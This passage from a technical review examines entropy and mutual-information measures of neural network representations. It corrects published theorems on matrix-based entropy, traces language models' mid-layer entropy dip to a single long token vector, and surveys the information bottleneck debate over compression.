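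K has at most min(N, D) non-zero eigenvalues, so the entropy cannot exceed log min(N, D). The D × D matrix ZᵀZ has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and using it takes less computation when D is smaller than N. *NerVE* (2026) applies the measure to the feed-forward networks inside language models and notes that it is mathematically the von Neumann entropy of quantum physics, which measures how mixed a quantum state is.

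Skean and colleagues define prompt entropy as the entropy over the token vectors of one prompt, and dataset entropy as the entropy over many prompts, each represented by the average of its token vectors. Either can be high while the other is zero. If all tokens in a prompt share one vector, and different prompts have perpendicular vectors, prompt entropy is zero and dataset entropy is at its maximum. If the tokens in each prompt spread widely but every prompt has the same average, prompt entropy is high and dataset entropy is zero.

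Skean and colleagues nevertheless argue that high prompt entropy promotes high dataset entropy. Their theorem assumes token vectors of length 1 and data with no preferred direction. It gives a dataset entropy of about log(D²/N) when prompt entropy is at its maximum and log(D²/N³) when it is at its minimum. But the proof leaves out the division by the trace, which is part of their definition. In each case, the averaged vectors all have the same length and point in uniformly random directions. Dividing by the trace removes the effect of length, so dataset entropy is the same in both cases.

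### Effective rank and a reversed inequality

The exponential of the entropy, exp(S₁), can be read as a number of directions. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly k, and for unequal eigenvalues it is a fractional count. Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) is also an exponentiated entropy. In the appendix of their preprint, Skean and colleagues compute it from the singular values of Z, divided by their sum, whereas matrix-based entropy normalises the squares of those singular values, which are the eigenvalues of K.

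Their Theorem 1 states that effective rank is at most exp(S₁). Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and an effective rank of 1.89. S₁ uses their squares, 4 and 1, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so exp(S₁) is 1.65. Effective rank is larger than exp(S₁), so the inequality in the theorem is reversed.

This holds in general, because squaring the singular values raises the share of the largest ones, which lowers the entropy unless all non-zero singular values are equal. The proof wrongly assumes that the singular values and the eigenvalues both sum to one while each eigenvalue is the square of its singular value. This is possible only if there is a single non-zero singular value. The corrected inequality implies that a high matrix-based entropy guarantees a high effective rank, but not the reverse. An example below shows that the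 gap between the two can be large.

### Why this is not the Shannon entropy of the vectors

The Shannon entropy of a set of vectors depends only on how often each distinct vector occurs, while matrix-based entropy depends on the vectors' lengths and angles. If 1,000 inputs produce 1,000 different vectors that all lie on one line through the origin, each vector identifies its input, and the Shannon entropy is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The matrix-based entropy is zero because the vectors span only one dimension.

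For vectors of equal length, matrix-based entropy never exceeds the plug-in entropy of the sample, and the two are equal only if the distinct vectors are perpendicular. If the lengths differ, matrix-based entropy can be higher. For example, if one vector of length 1 occurs nine times and a perpendicular vector of length 3 occurs once, the plug-in entropy is 0.33 nats, but each direction has a total squared length of 9, so the matrix-based entropy is 0.69 nats.

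The distinction matters for another of Skean and colleagues' theorems. It concerns InfoNCE, a training loss that is low when a network gives similar vectors to two altered copies of the same text and different vectors to other texts. For N samples the theorem states

$$\log N-\text{InfoNCE}\;\le\; I(X;Z)\;\le\; H(Z),$$

and Skean and colleagues interpret H(Z) as dataset entropy. The inequality is valid for discrete vectors if H is Shannon entropy. It fails if H is matrix-based entropy, since for the 1,000 vectors on a line I(X;Z) is 6.9 nats and the supposed upper bound is zero. A fall in matrix-based entropy is therefore no evidence that a layer has lost information about its input. The measure also changes if one multiplies a single unit's activations by 100, even when the next layer's weights cancel the change.

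### Diffusion spectral entropy

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, take eigenvalues from a different matrix, one that describes a random walk between the vectors:

1. For each pair of vectors, compute the similarity exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²/σ), where σ sets the size of a neighbourhood.
2. Divide it by the square roots of the two vectors' total similarities, which reduces the influence of densely sampled areas.
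3. Divide each row of the resulting matrix by its sum. Row i now holds the probabilities of stepping from vector i to each of the others or staying put.
4. Raise the absolute eigenvalues of this matrix to the power t, called the diffusion time, divide them by their sum and take the Shannon entropy.

The largest eigenvalue is always 1. If the vectors form two clusters and the walk rarely crosses between them, the second is just below 1, say 0.999, and the others might be 0.5 or less. Raising these to the power t = 10 reduces 0.999 only to 0.99 but reduces 0.5 to 0.001, so the entropy is close to log 2. Liao and colleagues prove that k well-separated clusters give an entropy of log k as t grows without limit, provided the walk never crosses between clusters. In practice, the similarity in step 1 is never exactly zero, so the entropy stays near log k only over a range of t. At very large t,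 the power of the second eigenvalue also approaches zero, and the entropy falls to zero.

The choice of σ matters as much. If it makes the neighbourhoods too small, every vector becomes its own cluster and the entropy approaches log N, as a saturated count does. For random vectors at t = 1, Liao and colleagues' bound approaches log N as the number of dimensions grows with σ fixed. In an informal explanation, *A Novel Entropy and Mutual Information Measure for High Dimensional Data*, Liu writes that the method is an alternative to Shannon entropy and is not meant as an unbiased estimator of it.

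In simulations with 500 points, diffusion spectral entropy rose with the data's true number of dimensions, while a binned estimate stayed at log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits. Liao and colleagues then measured diffusion spectral entropy in the second-to-last layer of six image classifiers during training. It rose as the classifiers improved, but it rose similarly when they trained on random labels and learned nothing about the true classes. The rise therefore shows that the vectors separated, but not that the separation was useful. Networks initialised at a low entropy also trained faster and ended up more accurate. According to Liu, though, Liao and colleagues set the initial entropy by changing the spread of the random starting weights, which could affect training for other reasons.

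### Middle layers and the entropy dip

The main evidence connecting matrix-based entropy to what language models can do comes from Skean and colleagues, who compared several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 are autoregressive transformers, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Mamba is also autoregressive but keeps a running state instead of using attention. BERT uses the text on both sides of each token, as do the LLM2Vec models, which are modified versions of Llama 3.

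They used the vectors from each layer as summaries of texts in 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which include classifying texts, clustering them, ranking them by relevance and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Because there are many intermediate layers and only one final layer, picking the best layer after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the intermediate layers' advantage. That probably doesn't explain a gap of up to 16%, or why the best layers tend to be near the middle in different architectures.

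On Wikipedia text, Pythia's prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it deepened during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast in image models. AIM, which predicts patches of an image in sequence, had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in its middle layers. The accuracy of four non-autoregressive models rose steadily up to the final layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training produces a bottleneck that filters out noise and keeps useful features.

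Mamba is a problem for this explanation. It is autoregressive, but its entropy curve was much flatter than Pythia's, and its intermediate layers still outperformed its final layer. BERT's intermediate layers also outperformed its final layer. Middle layers can therefore do well at these tasks without an entropy dip.

The correlations with performance are also less informative than they appear. Skean and colleagues report that all seven of their measures, including the two entropies, are strongly related to task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. The relationship was strongest for DiME (a measure of how well altered copies of a text match), curvature (how sharply the vectors turn from one token to the next) and InfoNCE. Their main analysis uses distance correlation, which has no sign. The signed correlations in the appendix are mostly negative, so layers with lower entropy tended to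 score higher. Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and neighbouring layers are alike, so almost any quantity that dips or peaks at mid-depth would correlate with scores that peak there.

Further training doesn't change prompt entropy in a consistent direction either. Of two LLM2Vec models, both fine-tuned from Llama 3 to produce better text embeddings, one had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3 and the other had lower. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher entropy than Qwen 2.5, and Skean and colleagues infer that the math model preserves more context. But if low entropy in Pythia indicates useful filtering and high entropy in Qwen indicates useful context, we can't use entropy alone to judge whether a layer is doing well.

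### One very long vector can produce the dip

Skean and colleagues left the cause of the dip to future research. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced it to the length of a single token's vector. In many language models, a few entries in the vector of one token, usually the marker that opens the text, become thousands of times larger than normal. These entries are called massive activations. The same token often becomes an attention sink, a token that carries little meaning but on which many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) put most of their weight.

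A single long vector is enough to make the entropy collapse. Take 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1. All 100 eigenvalues are equal, so the entropy is log 100, or 4.61 nats. Now lengthen one vector to 100 and leave the other 99 alone. Its eigenvalue becomes 100² = 10,000 and the others remain 1, so the weights are 10,000/10,099 ≈ 0.990 for the long vector and about 0.0001 for each of the others. The entropy is

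$$-0.990\log 0.990-99\cdot\tfrac{1}{10{,}099}\log\tfrac{1}{10{,}099}\approx 0.01+0.09=0.10 .$$

By this measure, the number of effective directions in the set fell from 100 to 1.1. Effective rank, which uses singular values instead of their squares, fell only to about 20. The Shannon entropy didn't change, because the set still had 100 different vectors.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let M be the squared length of the long vector, R the total squared length of all the others, and α (no relation to the Rényi order) the share of R that lies along the long vector's direction. The total squared length along that direction is M + αR. The largest eigenvalue of K is the largest such total for any direction, so it is at least M + αR, and its weight is at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R). The remaining weight gives the most entropy when it is spread evenly over the other directions.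 With r non-zero eigenvalues, it follows that

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

In the example above, M is 10,000, R is 99, α is 0 and r is 100. The rest of the weight is spread evenly, so the entropy equals the bound. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy was also close to the bound and αR was small compared with M, so the length of one vector accounted for most of the dip.

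They also measured entropy, attention sinks and the length of the first token's vector in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. When the first vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, the entropy dropped and sinks appeared. Changes in its length between layers had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads that form a sink. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grew, the gap in length narrowed and the entropy recovered. In Gemma 7B, the first vector was instead long from the start, and the gap formed as the other vectors shrank.

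Their most direct evidence comes from removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, no sinks formed, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. (They give these values in bits but plot normalised entropy elsewhere, so the contrast is more reliable than the unit.) In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grew in more than one stage, and they had to block every stage to remove the dip in entropy completely.

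Matrix-based entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again later. The data processing inequality holds for the vectors of all positions taken together, so later layers cannot regain information about the text that a middle layer has lost. The rise therefore cannot be a recovery of lost information, and there is no reason to interpret the fall as a loss of information.

The link to attention sinks is less secure than the link between long vectors and low entropy, which follows from arithmetic. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves found models in which sinks persisted after the entropy dip had gone. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), changing how a model normalises its vectors can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the normalisation and weights of a single layer,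 where they appear abruptly. It also reports that their direction hardly changes afterwards, which makes the vectors less diverse.

### Centring, rescaling and dropping the token

Several simple corrections are available, and the table shows their different effects on two sets of 100 vectors. The first is the set above, with one vector of length 100. The second starts from 100 mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 and adds to each the same vector of length 100, which is perpendicular to all of them. The entropies are in nats.

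| Correction | One long vector | Same long vector added to all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Subtract the mean vector | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | 4.61 | 0.0015 |
| Drop one vector (the long one in the first set) | 4.60 | 0.0015 |

Centring barely helps in the first set, because the mean contains only a hundredth of the long vector and subtracting it leaves that vector almost as long as before. Centring does help in the second set, because it removes exactly what the vectors share. Scaling each vector to length 1 restores the first set but leaves the second as it was.

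Prompt entropy resembles the first case, but dataset entropy can resemble the second. In an autoregressive transformer, the first token can attend only to itself, so an opening marker has the same vector in every prompt. If the analyst averages over all tokens, each prompt's average contains a share of that long vector. Centring then removes most of the effect, but not all when the prompts differ in length, because the share is smaller in a longer prompt. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) includes centring in its definition of the entropy and divides the entropy by log D. It uses the measure to study grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

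Scaling every vector to length 1 discards any information in the lengths. This loss is acceptable for many language models, since they rescale each token's vector anyway before it enters an attention module or a feed-forward network. Skean and colleagues found that the dip was strong in the residual stream but only mild in the vectors entering attention and in the modules' outputs before the model added them to the stream. They suggested that the residual connections filter out noise. A simpler explanation is that the long vector sits in the residual stream and rescaling removes its extra length.

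Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the dip still matters for performance. They repeated the 32 embedding tasks with larger models and found the best scores at 25% to 75% of the depth, where the entropy was also low. They argue that compression helps tasks that need a few broad features, while predicting the next token needs the later layers, where their models' predictions kept improving. The depths match, but the dip comes mainly from one token whose vector is the same for every text, so that vector can't help tell texts apart. A better test would shorten this vector without changing the others and then score the middle layers again.

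### Using the measure to choose layers and tokens

Several 2026 papers apply matrix-based entropy to practical problems. *EntropyPrune* (2026) computes it for individual image tokens in models that take images and text. It reports a layer at which the value drops abruptly, and it discards tokens with little information at that layer. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) builds K from one vector per generated token, on the idea that these vectors follow a few directions when the response is coherent and scatter when the model is uncertain. Using only the generated tokens normally leaves out the opening marker, which has a long vector.

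In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy can be used to choose useful layers for speculative decoding. In this method, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together. The more proposals the large model accepts, the faster text is generated. In EAGLE3, a common design, the draft model receives vectors from three layers of the large model, by default one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

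Goel and colleagues instead searched for the set of layers with the highest joint entropy. They concatenated the vectors from the candidate layers, which is equivalent to adding the layers' K matrices, so layers with longer vectors have more influence. They kept only the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain of the next token, which reduced the variation in entropy between prompts by 36% to 48%.

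For Qwen3-4B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 35, the default set (2, 18 and 33) had an entropy of 0.44 and the selected set (5, 23 and 35) had 0.63. A draft model trained on the selected set had 1.6% to 2.2% more tokens accepted than one trained on the default set. Layer 28, the best single layer by the paper's criterion, did as well on its own as the three default layers. The set with the lowest entropy (0, 1 and 35) did worst.

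This is better evidence than a correlation across layers, because Goel and colleagues chose the layers by entropy and then trained new draft models on them. The gain is small, however, and entropy alone was not enough to choose the layers. The first layer of Llama-3.1-8B also had high entropy, so they added a rule that when only one layer was selected, it must come from the second half of the network. Layer 35 of Qwen3-4B had an entropy of only 0.04 by itself, yet it appears in both the best set and the worst. The worst set also contains the two earliest layers, whose vectors probably contain little context from other tokens, and this could explain its poor result instead of entropy. The tests compared the selected sets with the default choices and the low-entropy set, but not with randomly chosen sets from the later layers, which would show how much of the gain depends on entropy.

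## Mutual information between a layer, its input and its target

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, high entropy alone did not identify useful layers. A layer's vectors can vary in ways unrelated to the task. The information bottleneck theory of deep learning therefore describes each layer by its mutual information with the input and its mutual information with the target.

### The information bottleneck objective

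Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a good layer keeps whatever in the input X helps to predict the target Y and discards the rest. For a layer's vector T, the aim is to minimise

$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth. The table applies this to the four animals from the first section, with β = 2. The target is the class, mammal or bird.

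| Layer | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B only | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Both units | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Unit A only | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Unit A alone does best. It retains all the information about the class and nothing else, so it is a minimal sufficient statistic. If β were below 1, the constant layer would do best, because I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) under the data processing inequality.

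A representation may also be random, so that input x leads to t with some probability p(t|x). The best random representations satisfy

$$p(t\mid x)\;\propto\; p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\,]\big).$$

In an optimal representation, an input is likely to lead to t if t is common and predicts roughly the same labels as the input. If cats and dogs belong to the same class, for example, the representation encodes them alike. Varying β traces a curve, the information bottleneck bound, which gives the highest possible I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T).

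Tishby and Zaslavsky also argue that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. They start from a result that limits the error in an estimate of I(T;Y) to the order of K|Y|/√n, for K possible representations, |Y| classes and n samples, and replace K with 2^I(X;T). For two classes and 4,096 samples, this term is about 0.06 if the layer retains 1 bit about the input and 128 if it retains 12 bits. The argument shows that compression can guarantee a small error, but a network might still generalise without it, because the error can be small even when its upper limit is large.

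### The information plane and its two phases

The information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves as training changes the weights. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to follow small networks through training.

Their inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, all equally likely. A fixed rule with a little randomness gave each string one of two labels, so the mutual information between input and label was about 0.99 bits. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, with 12 units in the widest and 2 in the narrowest. The hidden units used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins, as in the fixed-bin method described earlier, and computed both quantities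 over all 4,096 inputs. They repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights.

During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose, which they interpret as a fitting phase. I(X;T) then fell slowly over thousands of epochs, which they call the compression phase. They believe compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

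Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of training examples. Early in training, the average adjustment was much larger than its variation between batches. After about 350 epochs, around the time compression began, the variation became larger than the average. They argue that the weights then change randomly while the training error stays low, and that these random changes erase details of the input from the layers.

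One of their results complicates the link between compression and generalisation. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase substantially reduced the layers' information about the true labels, and they attribute this overfitting largely to compression. They did not measure information planes on images. For MNIST they checked only how the gradients behaved, although Conklin and colleagues describe the original finding as coming from networks trained on MNIST.

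### Why the true values cannot change in a tanh network

Suppose an input X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a single unit outputs T = tanh(X). Reading T precisely enough to distinguish 1,000 equal intervals of X gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information about X. Distinguishing a million intervals gives about 20 bits. The exact value of T identifies X, so the information grows without limit as precision increases, and I(X;T) is infinite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a theorem that extends this result to deterministic networks with continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh.

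For discrete inputs, I(X;T) is finite and equals H(T), as the first section showed. Tanh gives different outputs for different sums, so almost any choice of weights sends different inputs to different vectors, even when deeper layers have fewer units. H(T) then equals H(X). In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks, the true I(X;T) was therefore 12 bits and the true I(T;Y) was 0.99 bits in every layer at every epoch, so a plot of the true values would show all the layers at the same point throughout training.

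Their plots showed the information in the binned activations instead. The movement came from the bins and not from too small a sample, since they ran every possible input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller bins in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and the curves approached the constant 12 bits.

An invented example with one tanh unit shows how training can produce both a rise and a fall. The unit receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3 equally often and multiplies them by a weight that grows during training. The 30 bins are the same as before.

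| Weight | Outputs | Occupied bins | Binned entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.99505, 0.99999, 0.99999997 | 1 | 0 |

When the weight is small, the outputs are too close together for the bins to separate. They spread out as the weight grows, then crowd into the top bin. The three outputs always remain different, so the true mutual information between the unit and its input stays at 1.58 bits.

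Binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality. If one layer outputs 0.01 and 0.02 for two inputs, both fall into the same bin. A later layer can multiply them by 30 and put them into different bins, so the estimate rises with depth even though the later layer's output depends only on the earlier layer's output.

### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested three claims: that training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none holds in general. Tanh networks compressed because large sums of weighted inputs push the units' outputs towards −1 or 1, as in the table above. They found no compression in networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have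 no upper limit.

The 2019 journal version reports that compression also appears when each training step uses the whole training set, which removes the variation between batches. It also reports that when only part of the input mattered for the task, the layers discarded information about the irrelevant part during fitting, with no separate compression phase. Total information about the input, I(X;T), could still rise throughout training. Measuring only this total can therefore miss the kind of compression that the theory says is useful.

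The theory's proponents replied publicly on the conference's review site, complaining that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). The choice of estimator does matter. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in some runs of ReLU networks, sometimes before fitting, but no distinct phases in the average over 50 sets of starting weights. Networks with three other activation functions that have no upper limit also compressed, though less than tanh networks. Compression therefore doesn't require an activation function with flat ends. Nor is such a function sufficient, since *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh.

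Geiger tabulated 20 such studies. Five found no compression, nine had inconsistent results, and six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation. The studies used different estimators and networks, so their results are not directly comparable. The five that found no compression include Shwartz-Ziv's own later work with Alemi, which studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which mutual information is feasible to calculate.

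### Added noise and clustering

To find out what the binned curves had been measuring, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during both training and measurement, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Two inputs are then hard to tell apart if their vectors are close together compared with the noise, so the layer really does lose information. A network trained on MNIST made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.05, 51 at 0.1 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

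Goldfeld and colleagues estimate the two entropies in I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T | X) by running inputs through the network and placing a Gaussian bump around each vector in the layer. The bumps add up to a known distribution, whose entropy they compute by drawing random samples. The method's error has a proven limit, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units. For an error of about 0.8 nats (1.15 bits) in the small network from 2017, the theory required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more didn't change the result.

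In one example, a single noisy tanh unit receives the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from another. Training first separates the four outputs, so I(X;T) rises. As the weight grows further, the outputs for the first class converge at one end of tanh, and I(X;T) falls each time another output merges with the rest. With much more noise, these three outputs are never distinguishable, so I(X;T) only rises as the two classes separate. Whether the unit shows compression therefore depends on the noise level as well as on training.

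In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information likewise rose when the vectors spread out and fell when vectors of the same class gathered into tight clusters. Binned entropy followed the same pattern with different values. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had measured clustering. A linear network, which has no saturating activation function, also compressed because it projected its vectors into fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters.

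They then trained the noisy tanh network with a constraint that kept its weights from growing. Compression almost disappeared, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the test loss rose from about epoch 3,200 onwards while two layers continued to compress. The network that compressed less generalised better, which is evidence against compression as a general cause of good generalisation. It does not show that compression was harmful, because the constraint could have improved accuracy in other ways.

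Geiger gives binning and added noise the same geometric interpretation. He imagines 512 inputs whose activation vectors form four equal clusters. If each cluster has its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. It rises to 9 bits if the bins are so small that every vector has its own, and falls to 0 if one bin holds them all. Shrinking the activations has the same effect as enlarging the bins, and the noise level plays the same role as the bin width. An information plane can therefore show when a layer's vectors contract or cluster, as long as the reader knows the scale of the measurement.

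A binned estimate can also miss clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and the entropy still stayed close to the maximum possible for 10,000 images in every layer and epoch. Yet distances between activation vectors showed that the last two layers separated the classes, and the entropy of most individual units in the third layer fell during training.

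### Nearest-neighbour and neural estimators

Some estimators, such as nearest-neighbour estimators, don't use bins. For each sample, a nearest-neighbour estimator finds the nearest neighbours in the space of input–representation pairs, then counts how many samples lie within the same distance in the input space alone and in the representation space alone. If the input and representation are closely related, these counts are low and the estimate of mutual information is high. The estimate still depends on the choice of distance measure, and in a space with many dimensions even the nearest neighbour may be far away.

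A neural estimator trains a second network to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. InfoNCE, the training loss mentioned in the previous section, can serve this purpose. The second network gives each pair a positive score s(x,t), and the estimate for a batch of N pairs is

$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log_2\frac{s(x_i,t_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N s(x_i,t_j)}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes the score of the matching pair, so the fraction can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed log₂ N. Even if the second network is perfect, a batch of 1,024 pairs can yield at most 10 bits, less than the 12 bits in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks. Measuring 20 bits would take batches of more than a million pairs.

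Neither method solves the problem that the true mutual information can be infinite in a deterministic network. When it is, any finite estimate reflects the number of samples, the distance measure or the limits of the second network.

### Compression in 375 binary networks

Networks whose units output only 0 or 1 avoid the problem, because their I(X;T) is finite and can change as patterns merge or separate. Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments on such networks, three times each, for a total of 375 trained networks. They used Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's synthetic data and images from MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), and varied the architecture and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

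Nothnagel and Geiger measured compression as the fall in I(X;T) from its highest value during training to its average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs, divided by the highest value. All the experiment groups showed some compression, and the fall was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments. This measure is positive whenever the final average is below the maximum, even if I(X;T) was rising again at the end, so it doesn't identify a separate second phase.

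The clearest case was a network trained on MNIST. In its last hidden layer, I(X;T) ended slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which suggests that the layer had mostly settled on one pattern for each of the ten digits. The network's accuracy was 96.8%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, I(X;T) instead fell early, before most of the rise in I(T;Y), and accuracy reached only 53.3%.

Nothnagel and Geiger then correlated the final I(X;T) with accuracy on held-out data within each type of network. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. Here are the results for the last hidden layer of selected networks.

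| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Four hidden layers after a wide first one | −0.76 |
| MNIST | Hourglass | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 16 are significant at the 5% level. Twelve of those are positive, and in those 12, less compressed layers went with better accuracy. Two of the 12 come from synthetic-data layers that are too wide for the estimates to be reliable. In the hourglass and bottleneck networks, one layer's width varied from 2 to 10 units, and a very narrow layer could by itself reduce both information and accuracy.

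Whether compression goes with better or worse accuracy can also depend on the strength of weight decay. In a small LeNet5 trained on CIFAR-10, more weight decay reduced I(X;T), while accuracy first rose and then fell. A study would therefore link compression to better accuracy if it tried only weak penalties, and to worse accuracy if it tried only strong ones. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose irrelevant details, which is harmless, or information it needs, as in a network too constrained to learn the task. They add that this doesn't explain every case, because more weight decay increased I(X;T) in some networks.

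### Language models and n-gram labels

Conklin and colleagues applied the theory to large language models. They describe training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps only the information relevant to its objective. For a language model, the input is all the text up to the current token. Long passages almost never repeat, so it is impossible to collect enough vectors for each one. Conklin and colleagues instead use short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, as labels.

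If each word in "the cat sat on the mat" is a token and T is the vector at "sat", then at the token level the input label X is "sat" and the target label Y is "on". At the bigram level, X is "cat sat" and Y is "on the". Trigrams and quadgrams extend both labels to three and four tokens, while T stays the same. The longer labels in Y include tokens after the next one because, during training, errors in predicting those tokens also affect the current token's vector.

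Conklin and colleagues estimate each mutual information with soft entropy, the method based on random directions. They compute the entropy of all the vectors and subtract the average entropy of vectors that share a label, weighting each label by its frequency. They divide each entropy by its maximum and average the result over all layers. They call I(X;T) complexity and I(T;Y) expressivity. Most estimates use 10,000 samples of web text. They claim only to measure a value that allows comparisons on the same data, not the true entropy of a model's vectors.

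A transformer is deterministic too, but soft entropy spreads each vector over 100 reference directions, which has much the same effect as adding noise. The estimates are therefore finite and can change during training. They can fall because the vectors as a whole occupy fewer directions, or because vectors with the same label spread out. The second can happen when a token's vector comes to depend more on the surrounding text, so a lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten something.

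In OLMo2 7B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Complexity then fell, at about the time the model's prediction error began to level off. Expressivity stayed roughly constant during this fall at the token level, but it also fell with trigrams and quadgrams. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because longer passages before and after a token are so statistically alike that a model can't easily compress one without the other. They also found the two phases on two other datasets and when they gave every label equal weight.

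The pattern was less consistent across models. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 behaved like the 7-billion one, but the 1-billion model completed only the first phase and then fluctuated while its ratio of expressivity to complexity slowly fell. Conklin and colleagues infer that small models have difficulty compressing, but in the Pythia family the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion one was still expanding late in training. They attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set, about 300 billion tokens compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require varying model size and the amount of data separately.

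### Predicting benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They computed the rank correlation between each measure and the models' average score on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They used n-gram measures at the token level, and they call the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) optimality.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
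|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
| Ratio | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except the one for expressivity. Models with a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about the preceding tokens also tended to score higher. This fits the explanation that context spreads out each token's vectors.

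Preference information is the mutual information between the model's vectors and a label that marks whether raters preferred or rejected a continuation. Each prompt in the dataset has one continuation of each kind. The measure is high if the vectors for preferred and rejected text point in different directions.

The correlation of 0.76 is strong, but Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred continuations are often more relevant or more correct. A model that tells right answers from wrong ones could therefore have high preference information and high benchmark scores, regardless of what it represents about human preferences. Preference information also correlated with instruction following (0.39), while the ratio did not (0.07).

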